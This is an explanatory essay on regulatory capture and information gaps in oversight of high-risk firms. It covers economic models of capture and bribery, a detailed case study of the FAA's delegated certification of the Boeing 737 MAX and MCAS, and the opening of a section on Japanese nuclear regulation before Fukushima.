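# Regulatory capture and information gaps in the oversight of high-risk technology firms

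## Oversight, capture and information gaps: the basic ideas

Regulatory oversight means checking that a firm follows rules that protect people outside it. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, drug companies, chemical plants and banks all face some form of it, because their failures can hurt people who had no part in the decision and no way to judge the risk.

A firm usually knows much more about its product than its overseers do. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows facts about its product or conduct that its overseers do not know and cannot easily find out. The firm also has good reason to win its overseers over to its view, whether through money, jobs, argument or long acquaintance. When such efforts shift regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

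Capture and information gaps make each other worse, since an overseer who depends on a firm for facts is easy for that firm to influence. Each can also occur without the other, as when an incorruptible inspector misses a well-hidden defect or a captured one knows all about it and keeps quiet.

### Who does the checking

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can demand | How it can punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
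| Board of directors | In principle, everything in the company; in practice, mostly what managers put in front of it | Reports, internal investigations, a change of plan | Dismissing executives, cutting their pay |
| Industry body | What members submit, or show to visitors from other members | Adherence to a shared code | Expulsion, loss of standing among peers |
| Paid auditor | What the contract opens to it | Evidence on each point of a stated standard | Refusing the certificate |
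| State agency | What the law lets it inspect and its staff have time to read | Tests, records, entry to the site, changes to the product | Fines, recalls, loss of the licence |

Most of these overseers depend on the firm. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and only indirectly to passengers or neighbours. An industry body is funded by its members' fees. An auditor is hired by the firm it audits, and a firm that dislikes the result can hire another auditor the next year. The agency answers to the public, but it often has the least access to the facts.

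Real systems mix these arrangements. Under self-regulation, the firm or its industry writes and enforces the rules, with or without backing from a state agency. Under delegation, an agency lets the firm's own staff make safety findings on the agency's behalf, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

An overseer may not know what the product is like or what the firm is doing. A hidden fact is something the firm knows about its product and the overseer doesn't, for example that a valve cracks in the cold or that a drug damages the liver. Hidden conduct is what people at the firm do when nobody is watching, such as running a short test instead of the long one. An outsider with a laboratory can often uncover a hidden fact, but hidden conduct is harder to detect because it has usually ended by the time the outsider arrives. The overseer must therefore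 either watch continuously or penalize bad results.

A firm's results are ambiguous evidence of its effort. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) gives the standard formal account. A firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β is its technology (lower is better) and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The legislature can observe the cost but not β or e. In an invented example, a unit cost of 7 could come from a poor technology of 10 and an effort of 3, or from a good technology of 8 and an effort of 1. The firm with the good technology can therefore make less effort, claim that its technology is poor, and be paid for effort it never made.

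Safety records have the same weakness. A year without accidents could come from a careful firm with a dangerous plant, a careless firm with a safe one, or a careless firm that ran a dangerous plant and got lucky.

### When hiding a defect pays

Suppose a firm discovers a defect in a product it already sells. Hiding the defect gains the firm $100 million, which it keeps even if it is caught. The regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and would then fine the firm $500 million. The expected fine is 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million, which is less than the gain, so a firm that cares only about money will hide the defect.

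Suppose a firm gains 100 by hiding information. It will disclose only if the probability of detection times the fine exceeds that gain, which requires a fine above 1,000 if the detection rate is 10%, or a detection rate above 20% if the fine is 500. Raising the fine looks easier, since a legislature can do it with one amendment, while improving detection takes years and requires inspectors and laboratories.

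A fine can't take more than a firm is worth. If the whole company is worth 300, a fine of 1,000 takes 300 and bankrupts the firm, and the rest goes unpaid. With a 10% chance of detection, the firm's expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30, against a gain of 100. No fine of any size can deter this firm unless the chance of detection exceeds one in three. This limit matters a great deal for dangerous technologies, where the harm can exceed the company's value many times over. It is one argument for making firms obtain permission before they sell. Compulsory insurance and personal penalties for managers are other ways to address the problem.

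### Who sets the rules, and for whom

All of this assumes that the regulator wants to get the numbers right. That assumption comes from the public-interest theory of regulation, which holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices or pollution that harms outsiders. Under this theory, agencies may lack information, but they do their best for the public with what they have. If the theory is correct, most oversight failures come from a lack of knowledge or resources, and the remedy is more inspectors and better tests.

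In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries seek to use the state's power to compel for their own gain, and that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". His running example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figure cost the country $5 billion a year or more. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, that is about $25 each, too little to give people a reason to study petroleum policy. For the refiners, the same money was enough to justify considerable effort.

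Stigler argued that elections don't stop industries from winning favours from government, because voters choose one representative to decide every issue. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents, while most of the people spared the small cost of each favour never hear about it. Stigler's argument rests on the idea that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one, which he took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

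Stigler's evidence was uneven. The best of it concerned trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where the average rail journey was long and trucks threatened the railroads less. Stigler acknowledged that his data on occupational licensing were much weaker, and over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. A later retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's faults. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, now holds a milder version of it, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A safety rule can do good on balance and still favour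 big companies, because they can bear the cost of compliance and small rivals can't.

In Stigler's account, industries mostly wanted regulation because it kept out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends that concern to large technology firms and the rules for AI. With dangerous products, the more pressing fear is usually that firms will get the rules weakened. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and observe that much of the recent debate about capture has been about it. Stigler's reasoning applies here with little change. Another six months of testing costs one firm a great deal of money, while skipping it adds a very small risk to each of several million users, few of whom will ever know.

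### The inspector who keeps quiet

Stigler said little about how an industry's influence reaches the individual official. Laffont and Tirole's model fills some of that gap. It has three levels: a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency's budget determines the probability that it discovers the truth about the firm. If the agency finds evidence, it can reveal or conceal it, but it can't forge any. If it reports finding nothing, the legislature can't tell whether that's true.

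If an inspector finds the defect in the earlier example and reports it, the firm pays 500, so it would spend up to 500 to keep him silent. He would gain less than the firm spends, because both sides have to conceal a bribe and may go to prison for it, and a favour or a dinner is worth less to him than it costs the firm. If he gains 40% of what the firm spends, its highest offer is worth 200 to him. He will then report only if reporting is worth more than 200 to him, counting pay, promotion, professional pride and the fear of exposure.

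Laffont and Tirole write the condition for honest reporting as (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ, where s₁ − s₀ is the income the inspector gives up by staying silent, Φ is the value of his silence to the firm, and λ is the extra amount the firm must spend to transfer one unit of value to him. In the example, Φ is 500 and λ is 1.5, since the inspector receives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 of each unit the firm spends.

This undermines the earlier advice about fines, because heavy penalties on the firm do very little if the inspector has only a small stake in reporting. Suppose his stake is 150. If he settles for the least he would accept, the firm can buy his silence for 150/0.4 = 375, which is cheaper than the fine. If the fine rises to 2,000, the firm still pays 375, and a 10% chance of paying that will not deter it from hiding when it gains 100 by doing so. Hiding becomes unprofitable at that detection rate only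 if the inspector's stake exceeds 400 and the fine exceeds 1,000.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature can also reduce what the firm stands to lose from an honest report. It does this by giving the firm weaker rewards for cutting costs, so that the firm has less hidden profit to protect. This makes the firm less efficient and its output more expensive. No one pays a bribe in the model's solution, but the possibility of bribery still changes the rules for everyone. Finding few bribery cases is therefore poor evidence that influence doesn't matter.

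The model also implies that an agency's only bargaining chip is its ability to withhold information, so the groups with power over it are those that gain from ignorance, not the consumers who would benefit from the truth. The model assumes that the legislature wants to serve the public, which the paper acknowledges is a clear oversimplification.

### Jobs as payment

Cash bribes are uncommon, but Laffont and Tirole list other influences that have the same effect. Officials may hope for a job with the firm or its lawyers, and they make friends there. The industry can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, and it can give money or votes to the politicians who control the agency.

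Job offers have attracted the most attention, as part of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm might prefer offering jobs to paying bribes. When a lenient official gets a well-paid job, everyone still at the agency can see that the firm rewards leniency, whereas a bribe is secret and teaches the next regulator nothing. The paper's model also suggests that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually worse than making them conditional on what the regulator reported. Bans also restrict the movement of experienced people, who are scarce in technical industries.

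Both of those papers are theoretical. *A Theory of Soft Capture* describes the empirical support for bribery and revolving doors as "scarce and inconclusive". Individual stories are easy to find. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. That looks bad, but it doesn't show that the job affected the vote. The revolving door is best treated as a plausible channel for capture whose effect nobody has measured well.

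### Too much information, and a shared outlook

Firms can also influence an agency by giving it large amounts of information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes this process, starting from US pollution and toxics rules. When an agency proposes a rule, interested parties send letters, request meetings, file technical comments, petition for reconsideration and threaten to appeal. The agency must by law consider everything it receives, but no rule limits how much the senders submit, and Wagner calls this missing limit "filter failure". As the file grows, groups with little money run out of time and expertise and stop taking part, until the agency hears mostly from industry.

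An information gap can arise when a firm supplies a great deal of information, as well as in the usual case where it withholds some, because a single damaging test result is easy to overlook in a very long file. Agrell and Gautier's soft capture also involves information the firm supplies. Producing its own estimate of the firm costs the regulator money, while the firm can supply information free of charge, so the regulator can end up relying on the firm's figures even though no one has paid it to do so.

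Wagner's account is distinctive because it doesn't assume that officials are weak. Information capture can happen to an agency whose staff are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone and have merely answered every question at length.

Cultural capture also requires no bribe or job offer. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book to describe how regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary through long contact and come to see problems as the industry does. They may not notice the change. The idea predates the term. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised railroads. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be "to take the business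 and railroad view of things."

Olney's letter shows that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted that the railroads would capture the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it does not prove that they did, though scholars have quoted it as proof ever since.

### A test for capture

Because capture can happen in so many ways, it is easy to allege and hard to refute. Stigler added to this problem by recommending that economists infer a law's purpose from who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will always find some.

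Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a claim of regulatory capture. The person making the claim should define the public interest in that case specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong. They should also give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should give evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly account for a good part of the shift.

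Most allegations of capture fail for lack of evidence of intent, which firms seldom write down. Motive can't substitute for that evidence, because every regulated firm has one. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, is considered the closest to meeting the standard for capture, but proof of the industry's role is considered elusive even there. Stigler recorded that the board had not let in any new trunk line since 1938.

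This is a strict standard, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. It excludes Wagner's unintended version, and it covers Kwak's cultural capture only if firms deliberately set out to change how officials think. Whether a case counts as capture affects the choice of remedy, because stricter ethics rules will do nothing about excessive paperwork that nobody planned.

The same authors argue that capture comes in degrees. They call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation less beneficial but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and new rules. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they're right, showing that an industry has influenced an agency is seldom enough to justify abolishing it.

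### Other reasons why oversight fails

An underfunded agency can look identical to a captured one from the outside. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency that couldn't afford to investigate files the same report as one that investigated and concealed what it found. One way to tell them apart is to check what happens to the defects that inspectors do find. An underfunded agency acts on them when it can, while a captured one doesn't pursue them. This test isn't decisive, because the industry may have lobbied for the small budget, in which case the capture took place in the legislature.

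Honest error may also explain a decision that favours industry, since regulators make difficult judgements with incomplete evidence and will get some wrong. But honest errors should make some decisions too strict and others too lax. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated shift in the industry's favour, so one bad approval doesn't meet it.

An elected government may also make an open political choice to accept some added risk in return for cheaper flights or faster access to medicines. One can think the decision reckless without calling it capture, provided voters could see it and reverse it. Carpenter and Moss are more suspicious when an agency loosens its own rules without a vote.

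### Why disasters mislead

Most of the famous examples of failed oversight involve an explosion, a crash or a collapse, which makes them vivid evidence but a badly skewed sample. Suppose that 20 out of 100 agencies are captured, and that over ten years a captured agency has a 10% chance of presiding over a disaster and a sound one has a 2% chance. On average, there will be 2 disasters under captured agencies and 1.6 under sound ones. Captured agencies then account for about 56% of the disasters, although they are only 20% of the agencies. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would think capture was nearly three times as common as it is, and would read only about agencies that had a disaster, when more than 96 in 100 did not.

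Studying disasters alone also makes it hard to say what caused them. Even if nearly every failed agency hired its inspectors from the industry, that hiring may not explain the failures, since agencies that had no disaster may have done the same. The evidence is uneven too, because investigators search an agency's emails after an explosion but rarely after a quiet year. Carpenter and Moss observed that after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and right found capture wherever they looked but mostly offered little solid evidence for it.

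Disaster cases are also biased in the other direction, because some firms hide a defect successfully, nobody dies, and the case is never recorded. They therefore overstate how often oversight fails to prevent serious harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails to notice a danger. That estimate requires near misses, surprise inspections and the records of agencies with little to report, which are much harder to find.

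## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety certification delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner design, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing's own employees had made most of the safety findings behind that approval. The MAX entered passenger service that May. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

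The longest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its case rests largely on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents, and two other inquiries reached similar conclusions about how little the FAA understood: *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the US Department of Transportation (DOT)'s internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the Joint Authorities panel, whose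 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities (Bellamy, 2019).

### How Boeing employees make findings for the FAA

A manufacturer needs the FAA to approve a new design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets every applicable rule, and someone acting for the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA has never had enough engineers to make all of these findings, and US law allows it to delegate them.

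The FAA created the current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and had it fully running four years later. It works roughly like this:

1. The FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of designees, who are company employees with permission to make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chooses its own designees, pays them and supervises them.
2. The company writes certification plans that set out how it will show compliance with each rule.
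3. The FAA decides which findings to keep and which to hand to the unit. It is supposed to keep anything safety-critical or "new and novel" and to delegate designs that are well understood and low in risk.
4. The designees check the tests and analyses and make the findings that the FAA has delegated.
5. FAA staff review the unit's work, concentrating in principle on the riskiest parts, and the agency issues the certificate.

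The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 designees had 42 to 45 staff, depending on the source. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers among the office's staff, six of them senior, and two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it issued the certificate, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

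Under the older system, the FAA appointed each designee individually, and the designee dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. ODA put Boeing managers and advisers between them. This spared FAA engineers many queries, but the review panel found that it also prevented designees from raising concerns freely. One former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the older designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. This account may be too favorable, since the FAA began to doubt one designee's work in 1997 but didn't remove him until 2001.

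Boeing surveyed its designees in 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing already paid the designees' salaries, whereas the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model has to find a way to pay its inspectors.

### MCAS on its way to approval

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them differently, which changed how it flew. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On the MAX, it acted on readings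 from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four designees knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the result, and no rule required them to report it.

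At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff also discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, if they presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a designee agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name, but he left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

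In 2015 a designee asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor.

Flight tests had shown that the MAX needed help to meet the FAA's rules on behaviour near a stall. On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the biggest change to MCAS, a redesign that let it move the stabilizer further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

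Three FAA offices had a part in this, and they knew very different things.

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew of the 2016 redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the first crash, though it approved the removal of MCAS from the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's designees | Nothing until after the first crash, because Boeing didn't update the certification plans |
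| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight testing | Its test pilots knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but they didn't tell the other offices |

After a test flight in June 2016, a designee raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about bad sensor data. Boeing made small adjustments, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and didn't pass the concerns to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, as later happened in both crashes.

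Knowledge was also scattered inside Boeing, so the usual picture of information asymmetry between firm and regulator is too simple here. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told committee staff that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond. Individual engineers and designees held most of the important facts, and the ODA rules gave them little reason to assemble those facts for the FAA.

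### A million dollars an aircraft

Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In a contract signed in December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

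Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that computer-based lessons would be enough, and estimated that they would take about two hours. When colleagues raised the prospect of simulator training in March 2017, the chief technical pilot replied that "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

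In December 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. Those cases concerned other defects, so they don't show how much the FAA would have fined Boeing for hiding facts about MCAS. But even the full $36 million is less than a fifth of the smallest sum Boeing stood to lose to Southwest, and the FAA might never have found out. On these figures, a penalty of that size would have been too small to deter concealment. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA hadn't collected the extra money.

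### Two crashes, and the months between them

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX flying to Jakarta because a newly fitted sensor was giving false readings. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

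Pilots should also have had an alert when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that this alert didn't work on more than 80% of its MAX aircraft. A designee accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The alert wasn't classed as safety-critical, but it was part of the design the FAA approved, so Boeing had to deliver it working.

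In November 2018, the FAA sent pilots an emergency directive after its staff had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft. In December, the staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

As an illustration, if the fleet flew for 30 years and the 15 crashes were spread evenly, there would be one crash every two years, and waiting six months for new software would carry about a one-in-five chance of another crash. The real chance was lower by the FAA's estimate, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet, but it was still a large risk for a regulator to accept on behalf of passengers who knew nothing about it.

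Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The FAA said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Nine months later, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the agency's December 2018 estimate of the crash risk.

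### Capture, ignorance or an order from Congress

The House committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture", and Boeing's emails provide written evidence of intent, which most such claims lack. But most of the emails show Boeing keeping facts from the FAA, so they don't settle whether the FAA was captured. A deceived regulator may still be loyal to the public.

The stronger evidence for capture comes from cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing although their own experts knew of a danger. The committee describes such disputes over the protection of the MAX's rudder cable against engine debris and over lightning protection on the 787. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified about a third dispute, over the 787's lithium batteries. By his account, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing them in steel, and managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided against it. The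 FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013 and then required a steel enclosure. Three disputes on two aircraft begin to look like the repeated shift that Carpenter and Moss require. However, critics chose which disputes to report, and nobody has counted the times when managers backed their engineers.

An internal survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff suggests the problem was wider. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of those who replied thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, and they did so after the crashes, when morale was probably low. In the same survey, 71% said their immediate manager supported safety.

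Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, during the work to return the MAX to service. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, had ordered the investigation, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as a Democratic complaint. The tests covered the same subject as the 2012 result that Boeing had not disclosed.

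A shortage of expertise explains more of the original certification. The international panel found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). It also blamed the agency's "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established processes, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

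More engineers alone would not have been enough. The panel also found that Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, as Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but the information didn't reach the office that set the training requirements. Delegation made the shortage worse, because engineers who don't work on a system never learn enough about it to know what to ask. The panel found that the FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS and later delegated them to Boeing.

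The FAA's defenders can point out that Congress wanted more delegation, but the FAA itself decided to delegate MCAS. The statute has long permitted delegation without specifying which findings the FAA must delegate. A 2012 law told the FAA to work with industry on reforming certification, and the FAA responded by forming a committee co-chaired by Bahrami, who then ran its transport airplane office, and a member of Boeing's ODA staff. The FAA expanded delegation based partly on that committee's advice. Congress thus let the regulated company help decide how far delegation would go.

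Ignorance best explains why the FAA approved MCAS in 2017, while deference to Boeing best explains why FAA managers overruled their own engineers in earlier disputes. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash is harder to explain. By December 2018 the agency knew enough to expect more deaths, but an honest regulator could also have been afraid to ground a popular aircraft on incomplete evidence.

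### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated certification findings to people in the industry for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The engineers who design a flight-control computer are likely to know it better than any civil servant, and an agency that tried to duplicate their work would need thousands of specialists and would struggle to hire them.

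Flying also became very safe under this arrangement. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines operated more than 90 million flights with one passenger death. Over two decades, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%. If this is capture, it is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

That record is less reassuring about ODA than it looks. It covers only US airlines, and both MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign ones. Most airliners flying in those years also had designs that the FAA had certified before ODA was fully in place. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and the FAA grounded both, although the House staff concede that ODA doesn't explain every fault in either aircraft.

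In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60% and rely more on audits afterwards. They wrote that assuming a company under heavy financial pressure would always make the right findings "contradicts human nature". The unions had jobs to protect, but their warning was specific and later events supported it.

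These findings do not show that delegation must fail, since the House staff examined only Boeing's ODA unit and did not compare it with those of other manufacturers. The international panel observed that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept many of the certification plans, which did not appear to be common practice elsewhere. Letting a company's engineers check a wing against a written standard is much less risky than letting the company decide how to prove compliance for software that the regulator has never properly studied.

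### Reform, a lost door plug and the end of the prosecution

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, gives the FAA a say in who becomes a designee, and penalizes company managers who interfere with designees' work. A manufacturer would now find it much harder to lawfully withhold a result like the 10-second response.

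The FAA had allowed the MAX to fly again the month before, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. In its review of the new design, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the DOT Office of Inspector General in 2021, but the office still considered it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit.

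On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Unlike MCAS, which was a design failure, this was a production failure, so better scrutiny of type certificates would not have caught it. The next month, an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against designees but had not eliminated them, because the company still controlled the designees' pay.

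In October 2024, four years after the reform act, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's processes for overseeing production at its largest manufacturer "are not effective". The FAA wasn't using data to decide where to audit, and it hadn't designed its audits to give a comprehensive picture of production, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

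The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, in addition to the type certificate for its design. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume for some aircraft, with company staff and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can now regularly compare the aircraft it certifies itself with those Boeing certifies, a kind of check that was missing from the certification of MCAS.

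The criminal case ended without a trial of the company. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The department deferred prosecution in return for $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and the criminal fine was about $244 million, less than Boeing might have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. Shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors over how they had overseen safety.

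## Japanese nuclear regulation before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out nearly all the plant's power, three reactors melted down, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated three years earlier that a wave that high was possible.

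*Lessons From Fukushima* describes four inquiries, set up by the cabinet, the Diet (Japan's parliament), a group of private citizens and TEPCO. The Diet's independent commission concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. The cabinet's committee put more weight on poor preparation and weak expertise.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and its staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. An official who ordered an expensive shutdown might later work for colleagues whose plans the shutdown had disrupted. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

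Dozens of the ministry's officials had also taken jobs at power companies over the previous half-century, a practice known in Japan as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Toru Ishida headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, two months before the accident. His move shows how close the ministry and the company were, but it isn't evidence that TEPCO rewarded a lenient safety inspector, because he had run energy policy.

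NISA also depended on the industry for expertise. The official method for estimating tsunami heights came from a Japan Society of Civil Engineers subcommittee that included utility employees. According to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, the Nuclear Safety Commission spent five years revising its earthquake guidelines without a tsunami specialist on the panel. When TEPCO sent NISA its tsunami evaluation in 2002, the agency made no particular comment.

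### The whistleblower's name

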